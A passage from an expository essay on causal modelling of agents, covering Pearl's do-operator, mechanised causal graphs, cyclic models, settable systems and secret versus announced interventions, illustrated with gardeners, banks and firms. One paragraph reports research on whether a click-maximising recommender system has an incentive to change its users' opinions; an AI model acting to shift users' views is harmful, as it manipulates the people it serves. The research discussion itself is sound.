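This is the formula for a soft intervention that gives the sprinkler the mechanism r. For example, if r is "on if dry, off if wet", the probability of a dry season with no rain and the sprinkler on is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 either way.

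To send a false message, we add a node for the variable as the agent perceives it. The bank's graph becomes income → report → approval, with a separate arrow from income to repayment. The report normally equals the income. If somebody forges it:

P(income, approval, repayment | do(report = high)) = P(income) × P(approval | report = high) × P(repayment | income)

This gives the same figures as the edge intervention that sent "high" only along the arrow to approval, including the bank's loss of 3.6 per applicant.

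To open or close a channel, we add a switch to the graph, with season → reading ← switch and reading → sprinkler. The reading shows the season if the switch is open and is blank if the switch is closed. Suppose the gardener waters when the reading is "dry" or blank. Then do(switch = open) gives an expected utility of 5.5, the same as for a gardener who can see the season, and do(switch = closed) gives 5.0, the same as for one who can't.

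In their home insurance example, Hammond and colleagues remove an arrow differently, by restricting each insurer to decision rules that charge new and existing customers the same price.

A larger graph can represent even the difference between secret and announced interventions. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can think of a secret intervention on a decision as a change to its decision rule that affects only that decision, while the other agents still respond to the old rule. Secretly forcing a worker to get a degree is then like changing the worker's rule and sending the firm a false message about it.

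Kenton and colleagues define their mechanised models as ordinary structural causal models with extra variables, and they define interventions in the usual way, so they accept much of the argument for using Pearl's operator. It is harder to say what we have to know before we can use the larger graph.

The problem arises even with one agent. Suppose the switch has always been closed, so the gardener has only needed a plan for a blank reading. All rules that water on a blank reading have the same expected utility, whatever they prescribe for "dry" and "wet". If somebody opens the switch without warning, the gardener's expected utility could therefore be anything from 3.0 to 5.5. To get 5.5, we have to assume that the gardener has a sensible plan for readings that have never appeared.

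### Several solutions, or none

When two agents' decision rules depend on each other, the larger graph contains a loop. Pearl's definition of a causal model requires the equations to have exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables. Equations without loops always meet this requirement, but Bongers, Peters and colleagues show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (2016) that equations with loops may have several solutions or none. An intervention can also remove the only solution, or create one where there was none.

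Suppose Ann will go to a party if she has a lift and Ben is going, but not otherwise. Ben will go only if Ann doesn't. Ann has no lift, so she stays at home and Ben goes. Now we give Ann a lift. If Ben goes, Ann goes too, so Ben doesn't go. If Ben stays at home, so does Ann, and then Ben goes. The equations no longer have a solution, although we set only one variable. If we also make Ben go, they have a solution again, in which both go.

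To deal with this, Bongers and colleagues define a model by its equations alone, without assuming that a solution exists. Pearl's surgery is then always possible, but the resulting model may have no solution.

Game theory often avoids the problem of having no solution by letting agents randomise. If Ann wants to be where Ben is and Ben wants to avoid her, each going with probability one half is a Nash equilibrium. Having several solutions is harder to avoid. We could turn the rationality relations into functions by specifying how agents break ties, but this may not leave a single equilibrium. In the lawn game, suppose the gardener and the neighbour both water when they are indifferent. This rules out the equilibrium in which each waters half of the time. The two equilibria in which only one of them waters remain, because neither agent is indifferent in either.

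The modeller could add yet another node that selects an equilibrium. But its mechanism would have to specify which equilibrium the agents reach after each intervention, and Pearl's framework provides no way to work that out.

Another option is to model how the agents adjust over time. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, study systems that change continuously and are subject to random noise. One example is a ring of three bacterial genes, each of which suppresses the next. If an experimenter switches off the first gene, the second becomes more active and suppresses the third. Boeken and Mooij prove that a version of the do-calculus holds for such systems, even those with loops, if the equations meet conditions that guarantee a unique solution. They also warn that causal models are ambiguous when they leave out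 time without specifying how.

The lawn game is ambiguous in this way. Suppose neither the gardener nor the neighbour waters in the first week, and each then plays a best response to what the other did the week before. Both will water in the second week, neither in the third, and so on. But if they take turns to reconsider, the first to do so will start watering and the other never will. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't predict the outcome without knowing how the two adjust.

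### Settable systems

*Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) removes the requirement that a model's equations have a unique solution by giving each variable two roles. A variable's *setting* is a value somebody imposes, and its *response* is the value it would take given the settings of other variables. A principle such as optimisation or equilibrium determines the responses. Because responses depend on settings and not on other responses, the equations don't all have to hold at once.

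Their main example is a program that predicts Y as α + βX and chooses α and β to minimise the average squared error. Suppose X is always 2 and Y averages 10 (the numbers are invented). Fixing β at 3 makes the best α 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, and fixing α at 0 makes the best β 5. Each case has one answer. But the equations α = 10 − 2β and β = 5 − α/2 describe the same line, so solving them simultaneously gives infinitely many solutions, and Pearl's definition doesn't apply.

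Instead of using the do-operator, the modeller specifies which variables are free to respond together. This choice also affects what causes what. Each of the two numbers is a cause of the other if the program can adjust only one at a time, but if it chooses both together, neither causes the other and both respond to the data. White and Chalak then choose, among equally good answers, the one that is simplest to store and compute, which here is α = 10 and β = 0.

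We can treat the lawn game in the same way. If the neighbour waters, the gardener's best response is not to water, and no loop arises. But if both are free to respond, there are again three equilibria, and we need a rule for choosing one. Hammond and colleagues say that settable systems specify such a rule, which makes them useful for studying a particular learning algorithm. Their own causal games keep all the equilibria, so we can use them to check, for example, whether an intervention helps the worker in every equilibrium.

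White and Chalak present their two roles as another way to carry out Strotz and Wold's "wiping out" of an equation, so their surgery is much the same as Pearl's. They also explain explicitly why variables respond as they do, which Pearl leaves to the modeller.

### Mechanisms that respond to one another

Adding arrows between mechanisms in a larger graph also means giving up an assumption that much causal inference relies on. The principle of independent causal mechanisms combines modularity with the further assumption that knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. In the standard example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

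The job market violates both parts. If the share of hard workers falls from 50% to 30% and the firm knows this, it may switch from hiring every applicant without a degree to hiring none. The firm's hiring rule is also evidence about the workers, because a firm that plays a best response hires applicants without degrees only if at least a third of them are hard-working.

Researchers use the principle to infer causal structure from data and to build systems that still work when conditions change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it fails for agents' decision rules and for any mechanism that matters to those rules. They expect this failure to affect data about human societies and from programs that are still learning.

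An ordinary causal graph can hide the failure. Everitt and colleagues used one to argue that a system which recommends articles to maximise *predicted* clicks has no incentive to change its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, which depends on engineers having fitted the predictions to past clicks. The ordinary graph doesn't show whether the predictions were fitted this way.

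A defender of Pearl's approach could reply that even when the firm's hiring rule changes, its payoffs and its habit of choosing the best rule may not, so the model should be based on those. Lucas's criticism of economic models suggests a similar remedy. This is a good reply if people choose in a stable way, but it shifts the assumption of independence to something harder to observe. For example, a firm that used to accept any tolerable hiring rule might look for the best one once it faces more competition.

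The arrows between mechanisms may also have to change after an intervention. Mishra and colleagues note that a modeller who adds or removes an ordinary variable, or gives one a new mechanism, has to work out again which mechanisms matter to which decision rules. In an ordinary graph, Pearl's surgery removes only the arrows into the intervened variable and leaves the others in place.

### Changing a rule or a perception in practice

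We can write do(rule = r) without knowing how anyone would make the change. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, somebody can reprogram it. Changing a doctor's rule to "treat only severe cases" is less straightforward, because a hospital could use an order, a training course or a bonus. If it paid a bonus for every severe case treated, doctors might start recording mild cases as severe. The dispute about obesity raised the same problem.

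The rule also has to be more than a record of the agent's actions. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables so that every value of one is compatible with every value of another. If "the gardener's rule" is just how often the gardener's sprinkler is on, nobody can set the rule to "always on" while keeping the sprinkler off every day. This conflict disappears if the rule is a plan or a habit, which the gardener can keep while somebody else controls the sprinkler.

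An agent may also notice an intervention on the node for what it perceives, which further limits this approach. A bank that receives one forged report has no reason to suspect it. But only 40% of applicants normally have a high income, so ten reports of high income in a row would occur by chance about one time in 10,000. A bank that notices this will reconsider its rule.

Suppose a share f of low-income applicants forge their reports. If the bank keeps approving everyone who reports a high income, its profit per applicant is 2.4 − 6f. This is negative when f is above 0.4, so if the bank knows that more than 40% of low-income applicants are forging, it should reject everyone. If they all forge, the bank makes nothing if it knows and loses 3.6 per applicant if it doesn't. The calculation for do(report = high) gives only the loss of 3.6. To get the zero profit, we need an arrow from the mechanism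 for reports to the bank's decision rule.

### One agent and several

Some earlier researchers represented a soft intervention on a variable as a do-intervention on its mechanism variable. Hammond and colleagues say the two are essentially equivalent if there is only one agent and it has sufficient recall. With several agents, they can differ greatly, as in the job market.

Sufficient recall is a condition on agents that make more than one decision. In a graph of the agent's decision rules, an arrow runs from one rule to another if the best choice for the second can depend on the first. The agent has sufficient recall if these arrows don't form a loop. An agent that always remembers its earlier decisions, and what it knew when it made them, meets this condition.

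For example, a gardener leaves a key in the shed or on the porch each morning, and has time to look in only one place in the evening. A gardener who remembers where the key is will look there whatever the morning rule was, so the evening rule doesn't depend on the morning rule and there is no loop. A gardener who forgets has to guess, so the best place to look depends on the morning rule, and the best place to leave the key depends on the evening rule.

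Suppose the forgetful gardener always leaves the key in the shed and looks for it there. If somebody makes the gardener leave the key on the porch one morning, the gardener will look in the shed that evening and not find it. But a gardener who knew about this change when choosing both rules would plan to look on the porch. The forgetful gardener is in the same position as two agents who can't see each other's actions, so it makes sense that Hammond and colleagues exclude such cases.

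However, sufficient recall doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose the gardener with a good memory has left the key in the shed, and somebody unexpectedly makes the gardener look on the porch. The gardener won't find the key, but would have left it on the porch if they had known in the morning. The mouse looking for cheese is an even simpler counterexample. It has sufficient recall because it makes only one decision, yet it changes its rule after a permanent change to the ice but not after a change on a single trial.

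The two interventions are equivalent if no other decision rule responds to the mechanism that changes. A soft intervention on the original graph then gives the right answer, and the mechanism variables are just another notation. This is the case if somebody changes a gardener's rule for the sprinkler and the gardener makes no other decisions. If another rule does respond, the original graph can't distinguish an announced intervention from a secret one, so we need the larger graph. It therefore seems better to classify cases by whether another rule responds than by whether there is one agent or several.

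### Where the arrows come from

We can handle all of these examples by replacing some mechanisms and keeping the rest, so in that sense Pearl's operator is enough. But to use it, we have to know which decision rules respond to a change, how they respond, and which agents know about the change.

A defender of Pearl could say that any causal model needs outside knowledge. The hospital needed it to draw an arrow from nursing time to recovery. But the lawn game needs more, because the mechanism for the neighbour's rule has to specify a response to every probability with which the gardener might water, and no experiment could try them all. If we assume that the neighbour plays a best response, we can work out nearly the whole mechanism from two numbers, the 10 that a watered lawn is worth and the 5 that watering costs.

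That assumption comes from game theory, and the prediction depends on it. Suppose the gardener announces a new rule of watering every day. We would predict that the neighbour will stop watering. If the neighbour enjoys watering, or was away when the gardener announced the rule, our prediction will be wrong even though we did the surgery correctly.
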